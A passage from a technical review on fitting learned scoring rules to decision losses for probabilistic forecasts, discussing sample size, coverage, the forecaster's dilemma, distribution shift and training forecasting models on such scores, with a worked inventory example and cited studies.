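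Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compare training directly on decision costs with fitting an ordinary prediction model and then optimising. They assume independent, bounded data, a linear objective, a polyhedron of decisions and a model class that contains the true average costs. With no further assumptions, regret falls as 1/√n under both approaches. If near-ties between decisions are not too common, regret can fall faster under both, and it can fall much faster with ordinary prediction than with direct training.

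A small example illustrates this. A feature x is uniform between −1 and 1, and a decision z between −1 and 1 costs Yz, where Y has mean x given x. The model predicts x − θ, and the best value of θ is 0. Least squares estimates θ from the average prediction error, and its expected regret is σ²/(2n), where n is the number of cases and σ² is the variance of Y around x. Direct training on decision costs picks the θ with the lowest total recorded cost. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 cases, regret fell roughly as 1/n with least squares but only as n^(−2/3) with direct training. Doubling the data therefore cut regret by about half with least squares and by about 37% with direct training. Direct training learns less from each case because all values of θ between two neighbouring recorded values of x give the same total cost.

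The comparison can reverse when no model in the class is correct. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) concludes that training on decisions probably helps most in that situation. It also reports a bound by Liu and Grigas for a popular surrogate loss. The bound again assumes a correct model class, and it guarantees that regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. At that rate, halving the guaranteed regret takes sixteen times as many cases.

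These results concern the regret of decisions made with a trained predictor. None of them bounds the error an evaluator needs to know, which is how far her learned score will be from the losses of forecasts that others have made. Most also require an objective that is linear in the unknown quantities, and the seller's is not. A general caution still applies here, that learning from decision costs alone may take more cases because a recorded cost can contain less information than the outcome behind it.

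### Experiments with small samples

The full results of Shah and colleagues also show that the benefit of extra sample predictions depends on how flexible the loss is. In the web advertising task, the weighted squared error loss, which has the wrong shape, benefited little from them. Decision quality again runs from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

| Fitted loss | 50 samples | 500 samples | 5,000 samples |
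|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Directed weighted squared error | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Quadratic | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Directed quadratic | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The quadratic loss made nearly all of its gain by 500 samples. The directed quadratic, which has four sets of coefficients to estimate, started lower and was still improving at 5,000. One would expect this pattern from estimation error. Results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation for the quadratic loss falling from 0.17 to 0.04. Shah and colleagues write that all models perform better with more samples, but the network's results were flat.

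These numbers don't show how many records an evaluator needs, because the samples are separate for each of the 80 training cases. Even the smallest setting required 4,000 runs of the solver. The solver also returns the exact loss of each decision, whereas chance events affect real accounts. With such noisy records, the flexible losses would probably need even more samples.

Single outcomes add another kind of noise when a model trains on regret. A seller who makes the best possible order, 55.6 units, can still have a regret anywhere from 0 to 667, depending on demand that month. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) credits Schutte and colleagues (2024) with alternative losses that make the empirical estimate of regret more robust. The paper itself trains a model to reduce the average of its worst regrets. This may suit a cautious user, but it leaves even less data to train on. If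 "worst" means the top tenth, only 12 of 120 cases count towards the average.

Fitting the score to regret doesn't have quite the same problem. The outcome is one of the score's inputs, so luck in demand affects the score and the loss together. Luck matters again when the evaluator averages the score over months to compare forecasters.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, address limited data by restricting how far decision-focused training can change a model's predictions. They keep an existing model's predictions and multiply each by a learned factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The root-mean-square prediction error can then rise by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions, however noisy the decision losses are.

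Their benchmarks show why a limit might be useful. They trained three types of model on squared error and again on decision loss, using two synthetic datasets for each of two problems. In six of the twelve comparisons, training on decision loss gave higher average regret than training on squared error. The gradient-boosted trees did worse on all four datasets, with regret rising from 5.75% to 8.32% on one of them. The restricted correction reduced its base model's regret on all four datasets, but by at most 0.11 percentage points. Overfitting is only one possible explanation for the failures, since decision losses are also hard to optimise.

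In a test with 102 days of data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, Yang and colleagues allocated subsidies among 105 cities. Their restricted correction and an unrestricted network had almost the same regret, 2.39% and 2.40%, compared with 2.54% for the original model. The unrestricted network's squared prediction error was more than four times the restricted version's. The restriction did not increase regret here, and it kept the predictions usable for other purposes.

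### Safeguards

The simplest protection against overfitting is to use fewer weights. With 120 cases, going from 5 bins to 10 raises the extra error from about 4% to 9% of the noise variance, so the finer bins help only if they reduce approximation error by more than that increase. An evaluator can also place the bin edges so that each bin contains a similar number of past outcomes, which avoids weights that depend on only two or three months.

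She can also shrink the weights towards the plain CRPS by minimising

Σᵢ (b + w₁A₁ᵢ + … + w_K A_Kᵢ − ℓᵢ)² + λ Σₖ (w_k − c)², with every w_k ≥ 0.

The common weight c is fitted along with the others. If λ is 0, the penalty disappears. As λ grows, the weights become equal, and the result is the ordinary CRPS with a fitted slope and constant. Every value of λ in between also gives a proper scoring rule. Suppose one bin has a fitted weight of 21 with a standard error of 6, while the common weight is 13. If true weights typically differ from the common one by about 3, the best compromise moves 3²/(3² + 6²), or 20%, of the way from 13 to 21, which gives 14.6.

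The CRPS is a sensible starting point when the evaluator knows little about the costs, but shrinking towards it can hide which quantile levels matter. The seller's regret puts all its weight on one level. If she fits a quantile-weighted score, a strong pull towards the CRPS's equal weights would spread that weight across other levels, so she should choose λ by checking the fit on cases she did not use to estimate the weights.

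Early stopping has a similar effect on a network. Training usually picks up broad patterns before it fits individual cases, so the evaluator stops when the error on the monitoring cases begins to rise. If the chaining function starts as a straight line, stopping early shrinks the score towards the CRPS. The monitoring cases can't be used for fitting, though, and with only 20 or 30 of them the best stopping point is uncertain. A K-bin score fitted by an exact solver doesn't need early stopping.

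The evaluator should split monthly records by time. A random split might make March a training case and April a monitoring case. If the same supplier dispute raised losses in both months, a score that had fitted the dispute would appear to predict well. With 120 months, she could instead fit on the first 72 and check on the next 12, then fit on the first 84 and check on the next 12, and so on, for four checks. If the effects of such events last several months, she can leave a gap before each check.

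Shahroudi and colleagues suggest adding synthetic or bootstrapped cases to the training data. Synthetic cases can help if the evaluator runs new forecasts through the decision process, but bootstrapping cannot replace new records because it only repeats the chance patterns already in the 120 months of data.

Finally, she needs a test set that she has not used to make any of these choices. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, observe that the scoring rule used to train a forecasting model can be treated as a hyperparameter, a setting to choose by experiment. The number of bins, the value of λ and the function family of a learned score are hyperparameters too, and each comparison is another chance to pick a candidate that did well by luck. If ten equally useless scores had independent taus on the same 24 months, the best of them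 would have a tau of more than 0.2 on average. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but the winner's tau is always biased upward. Shahroudi and colleagues avoided this bias because they chose their architecture on synthetic data. An evaluator who has only real records can set aside the most recent months, choose one score without looking at them, and then test that score on them once.

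## When the training cases do not represent later decisions

An overfitted score improves as the records grow if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but often they do not. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that a learned score may fail to generalise if its training samples are not representative, and they name sufficient coverage as a condition for a good fit. Coverage is the extent to which the training cases span the forecasts, outcomes and decision conditions to which the evaluator will later apply the score. Without sufficient coverage, adding more records of the same kind does not help, and a test set from the same source does not reveal the problem.

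### Weights that the records cannot determine

If bin k of the K-bin score lies above every forecast sample and every outcome in the training cases, the forecast's distribution function and the outcome's step function both equal 1 throughout the bin. If it lies below all of them, both equal 0. Either way, the difference between the functions is zero, so w_k A_k is zero in every training case whatever the value of w_k, and the training cases provide no basis for choosing that value. Adding more months in the same range would not change this.

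Suppose that all recorded forecasts and outcomes lie between 40 and 100, and that the fitted weight is 1 at every threshold in that range. One forecaster then predicts with certainty that demand will be 90, another predicts with certainty that it will be 130, and demand turns out to be 112. The score of a single-value forecast is the total weight between the forecast and the outcome, so both scores depend on the weight above 100.

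| Weight above 100 | Score of the forecast of 90 | Score of the forecast of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 | 130 | 180 |

All three versions fit the training data equally well, but the third reverses the ranking. The forecast of 130 ranks ahead as long as the weight above 100 is less than 1.67.

Software still returns a number for the undetermined weight, but that number depends on the fitting method and is not evidence about the costs of very high demand. A standard algorithm for non-negative least squares starts with all weights at zero and raises only those that reduce the error, so it leaves the undetermined weight at zero. A penalty that pulls the weights towards a common value c sets that weight to c.

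### Outcomes beyond the recorded range

A network has no separate weight for each bin, so its activation functions determine how it extrapolates beyond the data. If the chaining function ends in a straight line, as it can with ReLU units, the last weight continues indefinitely, as in the example row with a weight of 1. If all the units are bounded, the chaining function eventually becomes flat and the weight falls to zero. With a flat tail from 100 upwards, forecasts of 130 and 500 both get a perfect score when demand is 112.

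A ReLU unit that switches on only above 110 outputs zero for every training value. It therefore receives no gradient from the data, and its slope depends on its random starting value and on weight decay. Above 110, that slope adds to the weight of the score, so two networks that give the same results on all the records could give different results for the next extreme month.

Theory about fitting the data does not determine which tail is right. Sartor and colleagues show that their construction works with any non-decreasing activation that levels off on at least one side, including ReLU and the sigmoid. Shahroudi and colleagues write that their monotone layers output values between −1 and 1, and that they add a linear layer to allow unbounded values. If every unit were bounded this way, the linear layer could only stretch the range, and the tail would still be flat. Their standard ReLU setting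 allows a linear tail, but they did not test either kind of tail on outcomes outside the training range.

In one of the synthetic tests, the data do not determine part of the weighting. The hardest of the four weightings has a small peak at −20, but the sine-wave data rarely fall below −12, so the fitted curve could match the true one closely wherever there were data and still be wrong at −20.

When extremes are rare, the records may contain a little information, but not enough. If demand exceeds 100 in one month out of a hundred, 120 months of records have a 30% chance of including no such month. If they include exactly one, with demand 10 units above 100 and a single-value forecast below 100, the estimated weight above 100 has a standard error of about 5 when the noise has a standard deviation of 50. More records would help here, but collecting twenty months with demand above 100 would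 take about 167 years on average.

### Why the evaluator should not score only the extreme months

An evaluator who worries about extremes may want to compare forecasters only on the months when extremes occurred. People often judge forecasts this way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecast predicted the rush.

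Selecting cases this way is equivalent to using the improper weighted score w(y) × S(F, y), where the weight is 1 for an extreme outcome and 0 for any other. According to scoringrules, if the true density is g(x), the forecast with the best expected score then has a density proportional to w(x)g(x). Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, they note that the public often discusses forecasts only after a disaster, especially one that forecasters missed. If evaluators look only at disasters, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy.

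The effect is large in the seller's case. Demand is again uniform between 0 and 100, and an alarmist forecaster predicts a uniform distribution between 80 and 100 every month.

| Forecast | CRPS, all months | CRPS, only months with demand above 80 | CRPS with weight only above 80, all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 16.7 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
| C (uniform, 20 to 120) | 20.4 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
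| Alarmist (uniform, 80 to 100) | 38.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

In the selected months, the alarmist scores best by a wide margin and the true distribution scores worst. The true distribution also appears biased, because its mean is 50 while average demand in those months is 90. This can happen even when every forecaster is honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* points out that separating cases by outcome distorts the evaluation even of calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The last column shows the alternative of keeping every month and weighting the thresholds.

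Another fix restricts both the forecast and the outcome to the selected range. For months with demand above 80, the evaluator takes the part of each forecast above 80, rescales it so that its probabilities add up to 1, and scores that. Holzmann and Klar proved that this conditional score is proper. However, the score does not depend on the probability the forecaster gave to demand above 80. The alarmist's forecast and the true distribution are identical above 80 after rescaling, so they receive the same score.

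When fitting the score, rather than using it to compare forecasters, the evaluator can give extreme months more influence without making the score improper, because the outcome is one of the score's inputs and the bin weights stay non-negative whichever months go into the regression. But she should not select months by their losses. If she kept records only of the months that went badly, her data would overstate the typical loss for a given forecast and outcome.

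### Forecasts from other models

Records that cover every possible outcome can still be inadequate if all the forecasts came from one model. Suppose the seller has unlimited noise-free records, with demand covering the whole range from 0 to 100, and chooses the quantile-weighted CRPS, which can reproduce her regret exactly. But her records contain only forecast B (55.6 with certainty).

All of B's quantiles are 55.6, so the records determine only the total charges across all levels, which are 12 per surplus unit and 15 per missing unit. A weight of 13.5 at level 0.556 gives these totals, and that is her true regret. Weights of 5.8 at level 0.1 and 7.7 at level 0.9 give the same totals. The table shows the expected scores when each fit is applied to other forecasts.

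| Forecast | Expected regret | Fit with weight at 0.556 | Fit with weights at 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (55.6 with certainty) | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| True distribution | 333 | 333 | 122 |
| C (uniform, 20 to 120) | 387 | 387 | 168 |

Both fits match every recorded loss, but the one in the last column would lead her to choose C over B, which would cost her 54 more per period. She could distinguish the two fits with a few months of records from a spread-out forecast, but not with another century of records from forecast B.

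In Shahroudi and colleagues' tuna test, the test months came after the training months, but the same model produced all the forecasts. The test therefore provides no evidence of how the score would rate forecasts from another model.

### Evidence from learned training losses

The best measurements of this mismatch come from decision-focused learning, so they are indirect evidence about scoring rules. Shah and colleagues fitted their local losses to noisy copies of the true values because they assumed a trained model's predictions would be close to the truth.

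They checked this assumption on the web advertising task by measuring how far each fitted loss was from the true decision loss, both on a set of such noisy copies and on the predictions of the model they had trained with that loss. The errors below are mean absolute errors in hundredths.

| Fitted loss | Error near the true values | Error on the model's predictions | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
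| Quadratic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Directed quadratic | 1.06 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.94 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| Weighted squared error | 1.04 | 4.48 | 0.58 |
| Directed weighted squared error | 0.92 | 5.58 | 0.50 |

The directed weighted squared error had the lowest error near the true values but led to the worst decisions. Its error was six times as large on the model's actual predictions. Across the five families, decision quality had a correlation of 0.17 with error near the true values and −0.997 with error on the model's predictions. Shah and colleagues extended the line relating decision quality to error on the model's predictions, and it reached a decision quality of 1 at zero error.

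The close fit to five points does not prove that the errors caused the bad decisions. Each model was trained on the loss being measured, so a poor loss may have pushed the model's predictions into regions where that loss fitted badly. The measurements show that a good fit near the truth is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. An evaluator who tested her score only on slightly altered copies of past outcomes could likewise miss its poor performance on forecasts further from those outcomes.

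In *Leaving the Nest*, Shah and colleagues replace the noisy copies with predictions from real models. They train one or more models on ordinary squared error and record each model's predictions for every case at regular intervals during training. These predictions become the samples for fitting the loss. Using a high learning rate and several models makes the samples more varied.

They designed a harder version of the linear task to make the difference matter. The model again fits a straight line to pick the best of 50 resources, but the utility is now 10x³ − 7.5x. It peaks at x = −0.5 and rises again towards x = 1. The printed formula gives both points a utility of 2.5, although the paper describes the one at −0.5 as higher. The curve is flat around −0.5 and steep near 1, so the best of 50 random resources is usually near −0.5. But a straight line is always highest at one of its two ends,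 so the model can pick a resource near 1, which is good, or one near −1, which is very bad.

Noisy copies of the true utilities usually peak near −0.5, so the losses fitted to them concentrate on resources that are never chosen when predictions follow a straight line. Straight-line predictions peak at one end or the other, and losses fitted to those predictions can separate the good end from the bad one.

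| Training method | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | −0.65 |
| Expert-made surrogate | 0.24 |
| Local losses, 32 noisy samples per case | −0.68 |
| Local losses, 2,048 noisy samples per case | −0.67 |
| Samples from models and feature-based weights, 32 samples per case | 0.69 |

Going from 32 to 2,048 noisy samples made almost no difference, because all of them came from the wrong region. The result of 0.69 is about the best a straight line can achieve. A line that slopes upwards leads to choosing the resource with the highest x, which has an average utility of about 1.7, compared with almost 2.5 for the best of the 50 resources.

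The 0.69 reflects two changes, because the method also makes the weights depend on features. Results for the original linear task show the effect of each change separately. With the weighted squared error and 32 samples, feature-based weights alone raised decision quality only from −0.95 to −0.77, while samples from models alone raised it to 0.77.

Shah and colleagues built the hard task to break the assumption that predictions are close to the truth, so the size of the gain is not typical. An ordinary model's squared error on it was 3.02, about the same as the variance of the utilities. In web advertising, where predictions were much closer to the truth, samples from models raised the result from 0.75 to 0.86 with the directed quadratic loss but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.78 with the quadratic loss. Shah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their sampling helps on tasks where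 the assumption seems to hold.

### Prices, limits and decision rules that change

A learned score reflects the costs that applied when the losses arose. Suppose the seller's price was 25 throughout her records and later falls to 15. Each missing unit now costs her 5 instead of 15, while a surplus unit still costs 12. Every month, one forecaster predicts 40 and another predicts 70, and demand is uniform between 0 and 100.

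| Forecast | Expected regret at a price of 25 | Expected regret at a price of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with certainty | 366 | 186 |
| 70 with certainty | 362 | 317 |

A score that matched her old regret perfectly would narrowly favour the forecast of 70, which now costs her 131 more per period. Adding the price as an input helps only if the price varied in the records. If it was 25 in every month, its effect can't be determined from the records, and neither can the weight of an empty bin.

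Limits on the decision can change too. If the seller moves to a cold store that holds only 60 units, she will order 60 whether the forecast is 70 or 100, so the difference between the two forecasts no longer costs her anything. The old score would still penalise one more than the other.

A change in the decision rule can do more damage, because the decision losses may no longer be a proper score. Suppose a cautious new manager always orders the 0.8 quantile, although the 0.556 quantile is still optimal given the costs. When he receives the true distribution, he orders 80 and has an expected regret of 414. If a forecaster shifts the whole distribution down by 24.4, he orders 55.6 and his expected regret falls to 333. A forecaster scored on his losses can therefore do better by misreporting demand to offset his rule. No proper score can match these losses for every forecast, because a proper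 score must rank the true distribution at least as high as the shifted one.

Conditions can also drift without any single visible change. *Leaving the Nest* splits the stock data for its portfolio task by time, so the validation period is closer to the training period than the test period is. With 32 samples and the directed quadratic loss, the new method was better than the older one on the validation data (0.186 against 0.170) but worse on the test data (0.134 against 0.146). Shah and colleagues attribute this reversal to a shift in the data, but the standard errors are as high as 0.02, so it could also be due to chance.

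### Losses recorded only for the action taken

The seller can use demand and her prices to work out what other orders would have cost, but many decision-makers cannot do the same. Tan and Frazier (2024) give the example of online advertising in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*. A company knows whether a user clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether that user would have clicked on a different one.

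Their method fills the gap with similar cases. It covers decisions with two options and trains a model to predict the reward of each option in each situation:

1. For each recorded case, find the most similar case in which the decision-maker took the other option.
2. Treat the difference between the two rewards as the amount at stake in the decision.
3. Charge the model nearly all of that amount if it clearly ranks the two options in the wrong order, almost none if it clearly ranks them correctly, and something in between if its predictions are close.

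Tan and Frazier prove that, as the data grow, the regret approaches the lowest the model class allows. The proof assumes that the data contain both options for exactly the same situation, so no approximate matching is needed. If the company never showed one of the advertisements to older users, its closest match for an older user would be a younger one, and the difference in rewards would partly reflect age.

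They tested the method on data from Yahoo's news page, which had shown each visitor an article chosen at random from a pool of 20. They kept two articles from each pool. To evaluate a policy for choosing between them, they took the visits in which Yahoo had shown the article the policy would have chosen, and calculated the click rate, the share of those visits that led to a click. The 95% confidence interval for the click rate was 4.11% to 4.45% with their loss and 3.72% to 4.04% with squared error.

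This evaluation works because Yahoo chose articles at random. If editors had picked articles they expected each visitor to like, the matching visits would not have been a fair sample, and the policy's click rate could have looked better or worse than it was. Businesses rarely set orders or prices at random, so most records of forecast-based decisions lack this advantage.

The seller's records can be incomplete in a similar way. When she sells out, she sees how much she sold but not how much she could have sold. If she follows forecast B, orders 55.6 units and records her sales as demand, no recorded demand exceeds 55.6, and the forecast looks perfect in every month she sells out. The bin above 55.6 is empty, so the fit cannot estimate what a shortage costs, although she has shortages in nearly half the months.

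People who override forecasts create another kind of error. Suppose a forecast puts demand at 50 with certainty, but the seller has heard about a local festival and orders 85. Demand turns out to be 90. Her recorded regret is 75, whereas following the forecast would have cost her 600. A score fitted to many such months would put the cost of a shortage at about 2 per unit instead of 15. It would describe her losses when she corrects bad forecasts, but would greatly understate them if she later let software place the orders.

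To avoid this, she can record both the forecast and the order. If she knows her costs or can rerun the decision process, she can replace the recorded loss with the loss she would have had if she had followed the forecast. Otherwise, she can fit the score using only the months in which she followed the forecast. However, she probably overrode the forecasts that looked most wrong, so those months contain few large errors.

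### What the remedies can and cannot do

Importance weighting is a standard response when the training cases have the wrong proportions. The evaluator multiplies each case's squared gap by the ratio r, the frequency of such cases in later use divided by their frequency in the records. If high-demand months will be four times as common in later use as in the records, each one counts four times as much in the fit.

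This can help when the function family is too narrow to match all the losses, because it moves the compromise towards the cases that will matter. If the family contains the right score and the records determine all its weights, the unweighted fit already approaches that score as the records grow. Importance weights may then simply add noise, since fewer cases carry most of the influence. A common measure of the effective number of cases is

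(Σ r)² / Σ r².

Suppose 20% of the 120 recorded months had demand above 80, and the evaluator expects that share to rise to 80%. The ratio of future to past share is 4 for those months and 0.25 for the others, so the 120 weighted months provide about as much information as 37 equally weighted ones. If only 2% of past cases were of a type that will make up half of future ones, 120 cases would provide about as much information as 9.

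Importance weighting cannot correct for a lack of overlap, where some later cases have no counterpart in the records. The ratio's denominator is then zero, and there is no recorded case to multiply. For the forecasts of 90 and 130, reweighting months with demand between 40 and 100 cannot determine the weight above 100. Overlap in outcomes alone is not enough. If a seller only ever received forecast B, reweighting that seller's months would not show which quantile levels matter.

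Adding forecasts from several models addresses that problem directly. The evaluator can backtest a few models on the same past months and run each forecast through the decision process. The models should differ in the width and shape of their forecasts as well as in their average error. It is unclear how many she needs. In one of the *Leaving the Nest* experiments, decision quality was 0.20 with one sampling model, 0.40 with four, 0.20 with eight and 0.58 with sixteen, but the margins of error were between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding models cannot fix a function family that is too narrow or produce outcomes that have never occurred.

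Simulated cases can include such outcomes. If the evaluator can run the decision process with a demand of 112, she can calculate the losses that forecasts of 90 and 130 would have caused. Those losses are only as accurate as the process's assumptions about demand above 100, such as whether emergency deliveries would be available. If she has only past accounts, she can't calculate the missing losses. The simulated forecasts also have to resemble real ones, since the 2,048 noisy samples in the straight-line task were easy to produce but practically useless.

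Holding out whole forecasters or periods can reveal poor coverage, though it does not improve it. A random split can miss the problem because the same models and conditions appear in both the training and test data. The evaluator can fit the score to all forecasters except one, apply it to the one left out, and repeat this for each forecaster. If the seller had tested the fit with weights at 0.1 and 0.9 on forecast C, she would have found an average score of 168, compared with an average regret of 387. Judging rankings this way requires a fair number of forecasters, because four give only six pairs.

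To test the score on changes over time, she can hold out the most recent year or two, or a period with different prices. To test it on extremes, she can hold out the months with the highest demand, fit the score to the rest, and see how well it predicts the losses in the held-out months. This selects cases by outcome, but it does not create a forecaster's dilemma as long as she only compares each score with the loss from the same month and does not use those months to rank forecasters.

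None of these checks works for values beyond the most extreme month on record. For those values, the evaluator can vary the undetermined weight and see whether the ranking changes. For the forecasts of 90 and 130, she would report that 130 is better if each unit above 100 matters less than 1.67 times as much as a unit below it, and then ask someone who knows the business whether that is plausible.

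## Training a forecasting model on the learned score

Shahroudi and colleagues suggest that a learned score, besides evaluating existing forecasts, could serve as the loss function for training a forecasting model. They consider this use especially promising but did not test it, because their study covers only evaluation.

Training a forecasting model directly on the decision loss can require solving an optimisation problem for every case in every pass through the data, and the loss often has no useful gradient. A learned score is faster to compute and has gradients almost everywhere.

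Errors in the learned score also matter much more in training than in evaluation. An evaluator might compare twenty forecasters, whereas a training algorithm searches a vast number of parameter settings for those with the lowest score. Some settings have a low score because they lead to good decisions, and others because of errors in the score. Suppose a thousand candidate models are equally good, and the score's errors for them are independent and normally distributed. The model with the best score would look better than it is by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of the error, compared with 1.5 if there were only ten models.

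### How training finds the errors in a score

The damage can be unlimited if the score is improper. Suppose a model forecasts the true distribution and is scored with the earlier two-bin score, which has a weight of 1 below 80 and −5 above. If the model moves a tenth of its probability to a demand of 1,100, its expected score falls by about 50. Moving that probability to 2,100 instead lowers the score by about 100, and the score keeps falling as the demand value increases. An evaluator could use this score for years without noticing the problem, because no sensible forecaster would submit such a forecast. But a model trained to minimize the score would soon learn to produce one. Shah and colleagues' unconstrained network, which led to worse-than-random portfolios, may have failed in a similar way.

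Non-negative weights rule out this kind of failure, but a standard fit may still give zero weight to demand above the recorded range. The model then gets the same score however it spreads its probability there, so that spread depends on its starting values and architecture. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, warn that zero weights can leave training without a unique solution. They add the ordinary CRPS to the weighted score so that every outcome value has some weight.

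### What propriety guarantees in training

Under a strictly proper score, a model that can produce the true distribution has the best expected score when it does so, so with enough data, training on any such score should lead to the same forecast. Wessel and colleagues point out that when the model cannot produce the true distribution, as is usual in practice, or when data are limited, each score leads to a different compromise. For example, training on the CRPS tends to produce narrower distributions than training on the logarithmic score.

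The seller's problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that her price is 100, so she should order the 0.882 quantile, or 88.2 units. Her model produces uniform distributions of a fixed width, and training adjusts only their centre. The table compares the ordinary CRPS with a badly fitted score whose weight is ten times as high below 50 as above it.

| Width of forecast | Order, CRPS | Expected regret, CRPS | Order, badly fitted score | Expected regret, badly fitted score |
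|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single value) | 50.0 | 1,275 | 50.0 | 1,275 |
| 50 | 69.1 | 716 | 61.6 | 890 |
| 100 (can match the truth) | 88.2 | 529 | 88.2 | 529 |

The tenfold error in the weights adds nothing to her expected regret when the width is 100, and adds 174 when it is 50. When the width is 0, both scores lead to the median, as would any other positive threshold weights. Moving a single-value forecast up past a threshold worsens the score by the weight there if demand is lower and improves it by the same amount if demand is higher, so the expected score is best at the median, where the two are equally likely.

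A bad learned score therefore poses the least risk to the model where a learned score is least needed, as in the last row, where the ordinary CRPS already leads to the best order. In the first two rows, a quantile-weighted score with all its weight at level 0.882 would reduce her regret to 529, but even a proper score could increase it if badly fitted.

### Weather models trained on weighted scores

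The closest evidence about probabilistic forecasts comes from weather researchers, who choose the score's weights by hand. Weather services use statistical models to correct the output of physical models, and *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) proposes training the statistical models on the threshold-weighted CRPS. According to Wessel and colleagues, this training usually improved forecasts of extreme winds but made forecasts less accurate overall.

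Training a model on a score that gives extremes more weight can make its forecasts of ordinary cases worse, even when the weights are tuned. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, trained models to forecast wind speeds in the Netherlands 48 hours ahead. Even with a tuned weight function, their linear models became more accurate for extreme wind speeds only by becoming less accurate for ordinary ones.

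Wessel and colleagues forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead. In their main comparison, the loss had a weight of 1 up to 12.5 metres per second and 6 above it, which makes it a two-bin score. They trained three kinds of model:

- a linear model, which sets the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero
- a neural network that does the same
- a generative network that produces samples and assumes no particular shape.

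They also measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasts are calibrated in the tail if winds exceed 12.5 metres per second as often as predicted and the speeds above that level follow the forecast distribution. The table shows the change relative to training on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | CRPS | Score for values above 12.5 | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
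|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.09% | 0.12% | −14% | 45% |
| Neural network | −0.11% | 0.28% | 10% | 49% |
| Generative network | −0.15% | 0.43% | 1% | 49% |

The extra weight greatly improved tail calibration and barely worsened CRPS. Only the linear model lost overall calibration, perhaps because it is less able to change the tail without changing the rest of the distribution. But the weighted score itself improved very little, so an evaluator who looked only at scores might have missed the improvement in tail calibration.

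Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. With the CRPS alone, the networks had nearly the same average score, but some of those with a bell-shaped forecast were well calibrated for extremes and others were badly calibrated. The extra weight reduced these differences. It helped most when tail calibration was poor, and it could slightly harm a network whose tails were already well calibrated.

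They also tried adding a direct penalty for poor tail calibration, which is not a proper score. In the linear model, this improved tail calibration by 65%, but the CRPS became 4.8% worse and overall calibration 187% worse. (The baseline was already well calibrated overall, so the loss was smaller than the gain in absolute terms.)

These results suggest that training on a reasonable weighted score is fairly safe. But the researchers chose the weights themselves, so they did not test the effect of fitting errors, and they did not measure decision losses. They also caution that wind speeds above their threshold do not necessarily cause damage.

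### Refitting the score as the model changes

If the evaluator learns the weights instead of choosing them by hand, she needs forecasts like those the trained model will produce in order to fit the score well, but she needs the score to train that model. Sampling forecasts from ordinary models, as Shah and colleagues did, helps only if the trained model's forecasts are not very different from those samples. Liu describes a similar feedback in methods that replace the solver with a neural network, because the network's errors become part of the training objective.

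In *Landscape Surrogate* (2023), Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues write this circularity as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a prediction model on a surrogate loss. The outer problem is to choose the surrogate so that it matches the true decision loss at the resulting model, which means the surrogate doesn't need to be accurate everywhere.

Their method, LANCER, alternates between the two:

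1. Start with a prediction model, either random or already trained for accuracy.
2. Make a prediction for every training case, solve the decision problem with it, and record the true loss.
3. Fit a neural network to all the losses recorded so far, including those from earlier rounds.
4. Hold that network fixed and train the prediction model to lower its output.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

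Each round needs one solver run per case, and the method never needs a gradient from the solver.

Keeping the earlier losses saves solver runs and can expose a surrogate that matches the true loss only at the end point. Suppose the seller's price is 25 again and her model produces single-value forecasts. A surrogate with its minimum at 80 could equal her true expected regret there, 414, and be wrong everywhere else. It would still satisfy the nested problem perfectly, although 55.6 is the better order. If an earlier model forecast 60 and had an expected regret of 336, a surrogate that fits both results must be lower at 60 than at 80. But the recorded losses may not reveal the mistake if no round comes near the best forecast.

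In a portfolio test, LANCER had a decision loss of 0.53 after at most eight rounds, on a scale where perfect information gives 0 and random predictions give 1. Training for accuracy gave 0.57, Shah and colleagues' local losses gave 0.55, and differentiating through the optimisation problem gave 0.52. The margins of error were 0.01 to 0.02, so most of these differences are small. LANCER had the lowest regret on a shortest-path problem and on a knapsack problem, in which a solver chooses the most valuable set of items within given limits. Zharmagambetov and colleagues say that having to choose and train the surrogate may be a drawback.

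These models predict single values for a solver, so their results are indirect evidence about scoring rules. LANCER's network also has no constraint that would make it a proper score. An evaluator could keep the score proper by refitting the K-bin score in each round, as long as she can calculate what each new forecast would have cost. A seller with only her past accounts can't calculate this, so she would have to place orders using the new forecasts and wait for the results, which would give her only twelve cases a year.

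### Surrogates that estimate their own uncertainty

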